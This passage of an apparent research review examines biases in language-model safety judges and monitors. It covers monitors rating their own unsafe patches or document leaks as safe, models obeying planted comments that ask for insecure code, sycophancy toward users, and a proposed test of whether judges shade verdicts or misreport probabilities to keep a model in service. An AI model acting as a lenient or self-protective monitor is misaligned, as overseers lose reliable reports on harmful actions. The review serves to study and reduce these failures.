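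When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one response. Given a random working patch and a random failing one, GPT-5 would rate the failing one higher about 1% of the time in the first case, 8% in the second and 11% in the third.

A more lenient threshold can't explain this. The AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding a point to every rating would leave it unchanged. GPT-5 mainly raised its ratings of failing patches, bringing them closer to its ratings of working ones. This may be partly because working patches that already scored near the maximum had little room to rise. Even so, the ratings contained less information about which patches worked.

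To test security as well, the researchers planted comments in the software that asked for unsafe code, and kept the patches in which a model had complied. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own. Unlike the fall in AUROC, this rise in approvals could come from a change in the monitor's threshold for approval, not only from a change in how risky it judged the patches to be.

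In a simulated office where a model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before it rated the harmfulness of code did not consistently reduce the bias.

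Ordinary tests of a monitor could easily miss this because they often use stored examples that another system wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Sonnet's own work. A developer who tested a monitor this way could expect it to misrank 1 in 100 pairs, then use it where it misranks 11 in 100.

The bias sometimes reverses. Seven of the ten models judged stored essays on ethical questions to be more harmful, on average, when Khullar and colleagues presented the essays as the models' own work. The effect was strongest when a model had actually produced what it was rating.

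### Commitment, consistency or self-interest?

Khullar and colleagues asked models to rate an insecure patch in a new conversation. They told the models that the patch was their own, that another model had written it, or nothing about its author. Each model's average ratings were typically within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale. If models were protecting their own work, being told that the patch was theirs should have made them lenient, so this result makes self-interest a less natural explanation. It doesn't rule self-interest out, because a self-interested model might doubt the user's word and accept work as its own only if the work appeared in one of its own earlier turns.

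Chae and colleagues seem to have found that language models score work higher when told it is their own. In the second part of their experiment, they told judges that a selection of story ingredients was either "your own selection" or another language model's. Scores averaged 0.43 points higher with the first label than with the second, whether or not the label was true. Six of the ten judges both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's.

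The two effects are closer in size than they seem. A shift of 0.43 points is about 7 percent of the distance from one end of a seven-point scale to the other, and half a point is about 5 percent of a scale from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues call their effect weak because the structure of the conversation had a much larger effect. A label may also influence ratings of story ideas more than ratings of insecure code, which depend less on taste. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility. A general bias toward one's own work would not explain the lower feasibility score.

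Even without any new incentive, people put more money into a failing project because they started it, and later remember the option they chose as better than it was. Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model's earlier output may act as a similar commitment.

A language model may judge its own work more kindly simply because it was trained to continue text and then to behave as one coherent assistant. In ordinary writing, people seldom propose a solution and call it dangerous in the next paragraph, so the model may likewise stay consistent with what it has already done in a conversation. When it sees the same work in a new conversation, it has the role of a reviewer, and reviewers often find faults.

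The bias was usually much weaker when another model had written the patch in the model's previous turn, although consistency alone would predict the same leniency towards any patch there. Perhaps the model has less pressure to defend code that reads as out of character, but this is a guess. To test the consistency explanation, researchers could have the model express doubts about its patch when it first submits it. A model trying to be consistent should then rate the patch harshly, while one protecting its own work should still be lenient.

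None of these experiments gave the model a reason to want the patch to be safe, unlike the experiments in which judges read that low scores would lead to a model being shut down. So the patch experiments show that a model's position in a conversation can distort its view of a risk, but they don't show wishful thinking in the strict sense.

### When developers grade their own models

Developers have practical reasons to use their own models as graders, and they can avoid most of the self-attribution bias by having the grader read a finished transcript in a new conversation. A separate judge that scores transcripts, as in Anthropic's Petri, is close to the baseline condition in Khullar and colleagues' experiments, unlike a coding agent that writes a change and then reviews it in the same conversation. Reviewing in the same conversation is tempting because a follow-up question is easy to add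 and can be cheaper to run.

A new conversation does nothing about family preference. The medical rankings give a rough idea of how much it helps to replace a model with a close relative as judge, because each of the eight models had exactly one relative on the panel. Let *a* be the number of places by which a judge raises its own answer, and *b* the number by which it raises its relative's answer, both compared with judges from other families. The 1.22-place bias compares each judge with seven others, one of which is the relative, so

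a − b/7 = 1.22.

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That figure averages over a judge's own answer and its relative's, so

(a + b)/2 = 1.27.

Solving the two equations gives *a* ≈ 1.39 and *b* ≈ 1.16. On average, using a model from the same family as the judge would therefore remove only about a sixth of the advantage. Ansari and colleagues point out that their family figure alone cannot separate the two kinds of preference. This estimate separates them only for the average of eight models on one kind of task.

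Other results are more reassuring. In Pombal and colleagues' medical test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each gave the other only about half a point out of 100 more than expected, and GPT-oss-120B gave GPT-5 about two points less. Rankings can make a small preference look large when the answers are close in quality. These studies also tested how models judge the quality of answers, and a judge that prefers a related model's medical advice might still be able to notice that model sabotaging a program.

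A constant bias would do limited damage to comparisons between successive models. Suppose a judge misses 20 percent of the harmful actions of any model in its family. If the true rate falls from 10 percent to 5 percent from one model to the next, the judge will report a fall from 8 percent to 4. Both figures are too low, which matters if the developer has set a maximum rate for release, but they correctly show that the rate has halved.

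The comparison fails if the new model resembles the judge more closely than the old one did, for instance because it learned from the judge's outputs. Suppose the true rate of harmful actions is 10 percent for both models, but the judge misses a fifth of the old model's harmful actions and half of the new model's. The reported rate would fall from 8 percent to 5, and the developer would mistake the new model's closer resemblance to the judge for an improvement in safety.

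Developers publish many of these grades in system cards, the documents describing how they tested a new model. To interpret a grade, a reader needs to know which model gave it, how closely that model is related to the one under test, and whether it read the actions in a new conversation. Scores from an unrelated judge on the same transcripts would help, but they wouldn't settle which judge was right, because the unrelated judge may share fewer of the tested model's blind spots but may also mark the model down for an unfamiliar style.

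## Do judges and human raters reward what they already agree with?

Human raters slightly prefer AI answers that agree with the user, but this is partly because the user is often right. Language-model judges rate a claim as more persuasive when it fits what they learned in training, even when told to ignore whether they agree. They also move their probabilities towards other people's opinions, which is sometimes correct. Most of these experiments can't distinguish disliking a claim from disbelieving it.

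### How ratings become training

Many developers train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict the raters' choices, then trains the assistant to write answers that this model scores highly. If raters tend to favor answers that agree with them, the preference model can learn to score those answers higher, and training will then reward the assistant for agreeing.

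Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether human raters favor answers that agree with the user, using 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and tested which features predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

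"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested how a preference model and crowdworkers judged responses to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable at choosing the correction as the misconceptions got harder. However, the crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so their errors show that a well-written falsehood can fool people, not that people reward their own opinions.

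*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade the answers in three sets of human ratings. The model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and also whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The figures below are the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

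| Ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, but in Chatbot Arena the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users comparing answers on an open website, whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose answers as if they had written the requests. People may be more willing to reward agreement when the opinion is really their own. But the two sets of ratings differ in many other ways, and the model used to identify invalid moral claims may have moral leanings.

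The preference for agreement did not change consistently when the user's claim was more consequential. It rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

Developers can also replace the raters with a language-model judge that follows written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model on judges' scores, and it showed 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement when the criteria emphasised these values than when they suppressed them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so the risk comes from particular criteria and not from automated judging in general.

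### Judging a decision by its result

Knowing how a decision turned out may change how raters judge it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy by five years, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The students gave his doctor's decision to operate an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died, although the doctor had faced the same odds. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

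Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. On average, they strongly agreed that outcomes should count, so many were applying a standard they endorsed. But those who said outcomes should not count also showed the bias.

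An outcome can be legitimate evidence about a decision. If a patient dies, the doctor may have ignored a warning sign the rater doesn't know about. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out by giving the students all the relevant information the doctor had. They also distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias, in which knowing the result makes people think it was more probable than it was. A rater with hindsight bias would say the operation must have been riskier than 8 percent, while one with only outcome bias would accept the 8 percent and still rate the doctor lower because the patient died.

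The same problem could affect safety reviews of AI agents. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files without checking for a backup, and a backup happens to exist. A reviewer who knows that nothing was lost may call the action safe, even though the agent was only lucky.

*Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested something similar in language models acting as agents rather than judges. In each of 256 invented tasks, an earlier run had used either the more or the less reliable of two tools, and the researchers set whether it succeeded. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson before choosing a tool. When the better tool had failed through bad luck, the lesson pushed some sessions towards the worse tool if they also read about the failure. If they instead read that the better tool had succeeded, the same lesson led to the worse tool in only 0.2 percent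 of runs. Lucky successes of the worse tool had no comparable effect. Judges that behaved the same way would punish bad luck more than they rewarded good luck.

### Persuasive, or merely true?

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models to rate arguments from 1 to 7 for persuasiveness alone. The 27,756 arguments take different sides on 1,263 claims, which are matters of opinion, misinformation or harmful statements. Some of the arguments are single sentences that give no reasons. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, since neither supports its claim.

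Among the 12 models with published figures for one version of the instructions, the average gap between the scores for harmful claims and their denials ranged from 0.8 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.6 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest gap on any set of claims was 3.4 points, more than half the range of the 1-to-7 scale. None of the four versions of the instructions, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed, removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation.

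The models' explanations suggest that they usually detected the lack of evidence. Zahraei and colleagues examined bare assertions that had scored 5 or more. In 88 percent of these cases, the explanation included a remark that the argument lacked evidence, but the model still scored it highly, often because the claim was true. In another 11 percent, the explanation cited a vague scientific consensus that the assertion didn't mention, and in 1 percent it cited specific sources that the model had invented.

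The bias also appeared when seven models judged debates in which both sides gave speeches with the same structure. The side defending the truth scored up to 2.2 points higher on harmful claims. Asking one model, OLMo-3-7B, for an explanation increased its gap from 0.36 to 2.86 points. Reasoning before answering seems to have let the model bring in facts it was supposed to ignore, though it may protect judges from some other biases.

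Training on preferences may make the problem worse. The open model Tulu-3 had a gap on misinformation of 2.44 points after training on example answers, which rose to 3.29 after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Is disliking a claim the same as doubting it?

The claim that bleach cures COVID-19 is false and dangerous, so a low score could reflect either disbelief or disapproval. Wishful thinking is a poor explanation, because a cheap cure for a deadly disease should have scored well if the models were rating claims by how good it would be for them to be true.

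To test whether beliefs cause the bias, Zahraei and colleagues invented a man, Dr Soriel Anvik. They trained one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him. Training on the praise raised the model's persuasiveness score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6. The average changes were much smaller, about 1.0 to 1.2 points after praise and 1.3 to 1.7 after criticism. They argue that the model cannot just have become more accurate, because there are no facts about an invented man.

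This is good evidence that training a model on a view changes how persuasive it rates claims that support that view. But the experiment doesn't separate belief from liking. A thousand documents calling Anvik smart are also some evidence that he is, so the model may have become more confident of his intelligence without coming to approve of him in any other sense.

A second dataset comes closer. It contains 2,947 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Gemma-2-9b gave "Black people should be allowed to own property" a 7 and the same sentence about white people a 1, on the grounds that the second sentence perpetuated racism. The 1 is hard to read as a judgment that the claim is improbable. The model seems to have reacted to what people often mean by such sentences, so disapproval can apparently lower a score without disbelief. This is one striking example, and it doesn't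 show how often this happens.

A fuller test would use claims that are true but unwelcome, such as that some terrorist attacks have achieved their aims, and claims that are false but harmless, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Disbelief would be the better explanation if the judge gave low scores mainly to the false claims, and disapproval would be if it gave them mainly to the unwelcome ones. This matters for safety because a judge that disapproves of a subject could report a high probability of harm for an answer that is merely unpleasant.

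### Measuring sycophancy about probabilities

A judge with no wishes of its own can still adopt its user's. To measure this, we could ask a model for the probability that a system will pass a security review, then ask again in a new conversation where the user adds that they are hoping it will pass. The usual way to compare the two answers is by their log-odds:

shift = ln[p₂/(1 − p₂)] − ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)]

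The log-odds scale reflects how much evidence a change in probability would need. On this scale, a move from 0.30 to 0.40 is a shift of 0.44. A move from 0.01 to 0.11 is also ten percentage points, but it is a shift of 2.50, because the odds against the system passing fall from 99:1 to about 8:1.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to users' beliefs rather than their hopes. Six small or older models gave probabilities for how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether they were culturally acceptable. Each model answered with no opinion in the prompt, then with an opinion from a named third person, and then with the same opinion from the user. The third person is a useful control because a model whose answers move equally far for a third person is not specially deferring to its user.

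In the models' first direct answers, attributing a view to the user instead of a stranger raised the log-odds of agreeing with it by 1.16 for the smallest Llama model, but by only 0.08 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini had already moved 0.32 towards the view when it came from a stranger. Without the stranger as a control, most of that movement would have been mistaken for flattery of the user.

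Atwell and colleagues then compared the answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. They asked each model how probable an outcome was before some piece of evidence, and how probable the evidence would be if the outcome did or did not happen. Together, these imply a probability after the evidence, which the model's stated probability should match. If a model's own figures imply 46 percent but it gives 40, a user's opinion that pushes its answer to 45 makes it more accurate by this standard, even if the user knows nothing. If the model already gives 55, the same push makes it less accurate. The results followed this pattern, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 the gains and losses in accuracy almost cancelled out. Average error can therefore stay the same even when a model is quite sycophantic.

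### When is a user's opinion evidence?

The standard in that comparison leaves out the user's opinion, so it counts any response to the opinion as a departure from the correct answer. That is too strict if the user knows something the model doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, the correct response depends on how much more often the user would express the opinion if it were true than if it were false:

new odds = old odds × P(opinion if true)/P(opinion if false)

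Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a system is safe, and its developer then says it is safe. If this developer calls 90 percent of safe systems safe and 60 percent of unsafe ones safe, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5, and the judge should move to about 39 percent. If the developer would call any system safe, the ratio is 1 and the judge should stay at 30 percent. A stated hope is usually weak evidence for the same reason: developers hope their systems will pass whether or not they are safe. A user's opinion is also weaker evidence if the user formed it from the same text the judge has already read.

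Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much of what looks like flattery is a clumsy version of this updating. They gave four recent models, two OpenAI GPT-5.6 models and two Anthropic Claude models, multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and more often when the source was described as having a better record of accuracy. However, they gave somewhat more weight to an unsupported claim when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third person.

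To check whether the models were trying to please the user, Shapira and colleagues told them in one condition that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false belief influenced them about as much as before. This is good evidence against the idea that the models had the right answer but gave the one the user wanted to hear. Training could still have created a habit of agreeing that persists without an audience. The questions had factual answers, and users' hopes might have a different effect on forecasts or safety ratings.

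Arguments can sway models more than bare opinions do. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user take each side of 38 topics with 13 assistants, in separate conversations. The median rate at which assistants sided with whichever position the user held was 50 percent when the user asked for their opinion and 79 percent when the user debated them. A good argument is a reason to change one's mind, but most of these topics, such as abortion and the death penalty, have familiar arguments on both sides. An assistant that concedes to each side is probably giving too much weight to whichever one the user argues.

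### Too rigid and too easily led

Judges respond readily to opinions, but *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that they often don't follow their operators' rules closely. The researchers gave 13 judges altered safety policies, including one that classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a set of multilingual prompts, the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts, although the new policies required them to change over 15 percent. Removing the original policy barely changed their accuracy.

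The judges could follow unusual rules in other circumstances. Most correctly applied an absurd policy that classed only ball sports as unsafe. When the researchers kept the altered policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges adapted more than twice as well. They therefore seem to have understood the policies, but their training had tied the word "unsafe" to a fixed meaning.

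Brown and colleagues, who used a false expert's notes to mislead judges with tools, found that judges can also have the opposite weakness and defer too readily to others. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work overturned about a tenth of correct verdicts. Claims attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect, and those attributed to an earlier LLM judge had the smallest. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports a similar order when judges compare answers with labelled authors, with experts favoured most, then other humans, then language models, then unknown sources.

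The strength of a judge's starting view explains some of this contrast. If a note adds 1 to the log-odds of harm, a judge that starts at 45 percent moves to 69 percent, but one that starts at 2 percent moves only to about 5 percent. The same judge will therefore seem easier to sway on borderline items than on clear ones. In *Safety is Contextual*, judges likewise relied more on explanations when the prompts contained unfamiliar slang. But the strength of the starting view can't explain the whole contrast, because many of Brown and colleagues' judges reached the correct conclusion from decisive evidence before they deferred to the note.

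The kind of information a judge receives may also matter. A safety policy gives the judge a rule to apply, whereas an expert's note gives it the answer. When Brown and colleagues varied the wording, a statement that an error was present influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than an instruction to check for the error. If an operator writes a careful policy and then pastes in a colleague's first impression, the verdict may therefore reflect the impression more than the policy. This inference is tentative because the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

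Making a judge harder to sway can also make it harder to correct. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus adopted a credible source's suggestion only 27 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet. Half of the credible source's suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong.

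Brown and colleagues found the same trade-off within a single judge. False notes overturned 18 percent of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, and true notes corrected 30 percent of its mistakes. An instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut these rates to 5 and 12 percent.

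## How can a safety judge be tested for this bias, and what reduces it?

A good test changes only what the judge is told its verdict will cause, and compares the results with those from passages of equal length that give the judge no stake in the verdict. Detecting a shift of five percentage points takes about 470 items, roughly three times as many as Gupta and colleagues had for each type of answer on a safety benchmark. The simplest remedy is to leave the consequences out of the judge's instructions. Adding judges from other companies helps much less because they tend to make the same mistakes.

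### Six passages and two questions

The test starts with a fixed set of answers, which people label harmful or harmless under a written policy without knowing which model wrote each one. Most of the answers should be borderline, like the bleach description, because a stake is most likely to change those verdicts. The rest should be clear cases, so that researchers can calculate d' and c. Researchers should ideally identify the borderline answers without using the judge's own uncertainty. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* used records that people had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard, and counted a record as ambiguous if the two labels differed.

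The judge reads each answer in a new conversation, with the same policy every time and one of six passages of equal length:

| Who is affected | Good consequence | Bad consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated model | If you answer "unsafe", the model that wrote this stays in service | If you answer "unsafe", the model that wrote this goes out of service |
| The public | If you answer "unsafe", a free health helpline stays open | If you answer "unsafe", a free health helpline closes |
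| Neutral passage | Whatever you answer, an unrelated archive stays open | Whatever you answer, an unrelated archive closes |

The main measure is how much less often the judge gives an "unsafe" verdict when the consequence is bad than when it is good. This comparison cancels out the effects of anything the two passages share, such as their length or the reminder that this is an evaluation. The neutral row shows whether gloomy words alone make the judge more lenient. If the judge becomes more lenient only in the top row, it seems to be protecting the model. If the shift is equal in the top two rows, the judge may be reluctant to cause any bad outcome.

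The tester asks the judge for a verdict in one group of conversations and for the probability that the answer is harmful in another. Both groups can use the same items because the judge has no memory of earlier conversations. In the probability group, the consequence should apply when the judge's estimate exceeds a stated threshold.

A judge that knows its probability estimate will decide whether a model stays in service might report a low number without believing it. Researchers should therefore repeat the probability questions, but tell the judge that the model will be taken out of service if a human panel has already found the answer harmful. The judge can't influence that finding, so it gains nothing by giving a false estimate. If its estimate still drops, wishful thinking is a much better explanation than deliberate misreporting.

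| Explanation | Verdicts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Softer when the consequence is bad | Lower when the consequence is bad, even if the panel has already decided |
| Changed threshold | Softer when the consequence is bad | No change |
| Misleading report | Softer when the consequence is bad | Lower only if the judge's own figure decides |
| Sensitivity to added text | All six passages, including the neutral ones, move verdicts the same way | May move in the same way |
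| Noise | No larger shift than between identical runs | No larger shift than between identical runs |

A judge can change both its belief and its threshold. To separate the two, researchers can match each item's verdict with the probability from the other group and find the threshold, which is the probability at which the judge becomes more likely than not to say "unsafe". For example, the threshold might rise from 30 percent with the good consequence to 40 percent with the bad one, while the probability estimates fall by 5 points.

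The test also needs a condition that should change the verdicts, such as a more lenient policy. If that has no effect, the test is probably too weak to detect the effect of a stake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines such positive controls with a comparison of two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. It also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. Without that limit, researchers can't tell whether there is no important effect or they tested too few items to see one.

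### How many items?

Because the judge sees the same item under both consequences, the right analysis is a paired one. McNemar's test uses only the items whose verdict differs between the two conditions, and asks whether more of them moved one way than the other. Let D be the share of items whose verdict differs, and d the net shift. If 10 percent of items move from "unsafe" to "safe" and 5 percent move the other way, D is 0.15 and d is 0.05. The number of items needed is

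n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift if it is real. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two screening tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. With D = 0.15 and d = 0.05,

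n = [1.96 × 0.387 + 0.84 × 0.384]² / 0.0025 ≈ 470.

With 150 items, a test has only about a 35 percent chance of detecting the same shift. A test of that size reliably detects only shifts of about 9 points or more, and 9 points is close to the largest shift Gupta and colleagues found on a safety benchmark. They acknowledge that some of their groups of 150 were too small to test separately. To detect a shift of 2.7 points, the average drop on HarmBench, a researcher would need about 1,600 items if 15 percent of verdicts still differed.

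Showing that a stake has more effect than a neutral passage takes more items, because it means comparing two shifts, each with its own noise. Detecting a five-point difference between the shifts requires about 940 items if their noise is independent. Running every condition, including one with no passage, twice on 940 items would take about 34,000 judgments for a single judge. Gupta and colleagues collected 18,240 from three judges, so this experiment would be larger but not impractical.

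The choice of significance test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the ordinary McNemar test and its mid-p version have similar power, while the exact conditional version has considerably less.

### Why every condition needs a rerun

A judge model can give a different verdict when it sees the same prompt again. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (October 2026) measured this by having GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Even at temperature zero, an identical rerun changed 21.2 percent of the outcomes, although the overall score moved by only about one point. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

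If a researcher ran that judge once without a threat and once with it, about a fifth of the verdicts would change even if the threat had no effect. The net shift is less noisy, but if 21.2 percent of the verdicts on 150 items changed at random, it would still exceed 3.8 points about a third of the time. Most of the individual shifts Gupta and colleagues reported were smaller than 3.8 points.

Safety verdicts are probably steadier than the Arena-Hard outcomes, because those outcomes include ties. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four judges at temperature zero and found that 0.13 to 10 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, but about 40 percent of verdicts on close calls changed. A test made up mostly of borderline answers will therefore be noisier than a judge's average suggests.

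The noise also depends on the answer format. In the Arena-Hard study, reruns changed 17.7 to 21.2 percent of outcomes when GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, but only 2.0 to 7.0 percent when it gave the verdict alone. Reruns of the verdict condition therefore can't be used to estimate noise in the probability condition. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's rate of changed verdicts from 13.9 to 7.9 percent.

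Reruns also make the test more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that pairing items and averaging over repeated runs can detect differences several times smaller than a simple comparison can. If averaging lowered D from 0.15 to 0.08, the test would need about 250 items instead of 470 by the formula.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* applies this approach to safety judges. The researchers ran each prompt three times to measure noise, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. The rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the noise. Between 18 and 43 percent of the changes were on items that people had found clear, so ambiguity can't explain all of them.

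### Hiding the consequences

An operator who doesn't want the threat of shutdown to affect a verdict can leave the threat out of the prompt. This takes no extra work when the operator writes the prompt, and it works whether the threat would have changed the judge's belief, its threshold or only its report. However, a capable model may still infer that low safety scores have consequences, so this is only a partial solution.

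Telling the judge to ignore the consequences is a poor substitute for hiding them. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. They measured how far each decision was from the one the same model made without those facts. For GPT-4.1, the average distance on the log-odds scale was 3.85 with no special instruction, 4.64 when they told the model to ignore race and gender, and 9.24 when they asked what it would have decided without knowing them. These instructions reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but they made individual decisions less like those made without the facts.

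Adding a redacted version of the case to the same conversation and telling the model to consider only that version didn't solve the problem either (the distance was 7.25). Sending the redacted case to a new copy of the model and showing the copy's answer to the original model did work, because the original usually adopted that answer. A safety team can use the copy's answer directly, without showing it to the original model. The team should also do the redaction itself, since GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its own redacted cases when told to ignore race and gender.

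Other warnings have had mixed results. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to favour the user in a dispute, it became biased against the user. The OptimismBench study's warning about optimism lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate, but a lower average doesn't show that the warning corrected a bias. A warning takes only a sentence to add, but an operator has to test it on labelled items before relying on it.

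A new conversation also removes most of the self-attribution bias, as the patch experiments showed, though the judge has to read the material again. Hiding authorship is harder. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that changing superficial features such as word choice made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. But when the researchers removed more of the stylistic differences, the preference returned. A judge can still recognise its own answer by the opinion it expresses, and disguising that opinion would change the answer being graded.

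### What the judge still needs to see

Hiding too much information from a judge can make its judgments worse. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages it had found did not settle the question. A judge that saw only this careful answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

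A better judge doesn't make up for missing information. On a set of factual claims, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had balanced accuracies of 56.5 to 58.7 percent without the source material and 77.5 to 79.5 percent with it, where guessing would score 50. The harm can grow if a system acts on the judge's complaints. In one task, Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work on the advice of a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of requirements the work met fell from 84 to 70 percent.

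A safety judge needs facts about an answer's likely effects, such as whether the reader of the bleach answer is a child or a poison-control nurse. It doesn't need facts about the consequences of its verdict, such as what will happen to the model. Some sentences contain both kinds of fact. "High scores will lead to release to millions of users" describes a reward, but it also suggests that many untrained people will read such answers. An operator can keep only the relevant part by writing "assume that the reader is a member of the public with no training in chemistry".

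Giving a judge the right facts doesn't have to take much text. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the most relevant 11 percent of the source material, it found 98 percent as many errors as it did with the whole source. But more context isn't always better, since adding a plausible but wrong document increased false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

### Probabilities and repeated estimates

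If a stake changes only the judge's threshold, the operator can ask the judge for a probability of harm and apply its own threshold. This takes almost no extra computing, but the operator needs labelled items to check that, for example, about 40 percent of the answers rated at 40 percent are harmful. It doesn't help if the stake has already lowered the judge's estimate.

Asking a model for several estimates does not always correct a bad one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared single answers with sets of five weighted estimates. One question described a keen birdwatcher and asked for the probability that he was both a lorry driver and a member of a birdwatching club. When asked for a single estimate, a model answered 2 percent. When asked for five, it gave values from 0.5 to 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.925 percent.

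The method may do little because the five numbers in that example come from a single response, so whatever distorted one probably distorted the others. Jhang specified 45 tests before the main experiment, and 11 confirmed the predicted direction. Only one of these effects passed the minimum size set in advance, and it was an *increase* in error.

In a later experiment, Jhang found that asking for estimates with weights, rather than estimates alone, raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points. It also widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of the same question by 3.88 points. Using the weights to calculate the average made almost no difference, so both increases came from asking for them. The problems did not involve safety judgments, but the results are a good reason to test the method before requiring the longer answers.

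### Why more judges may not help

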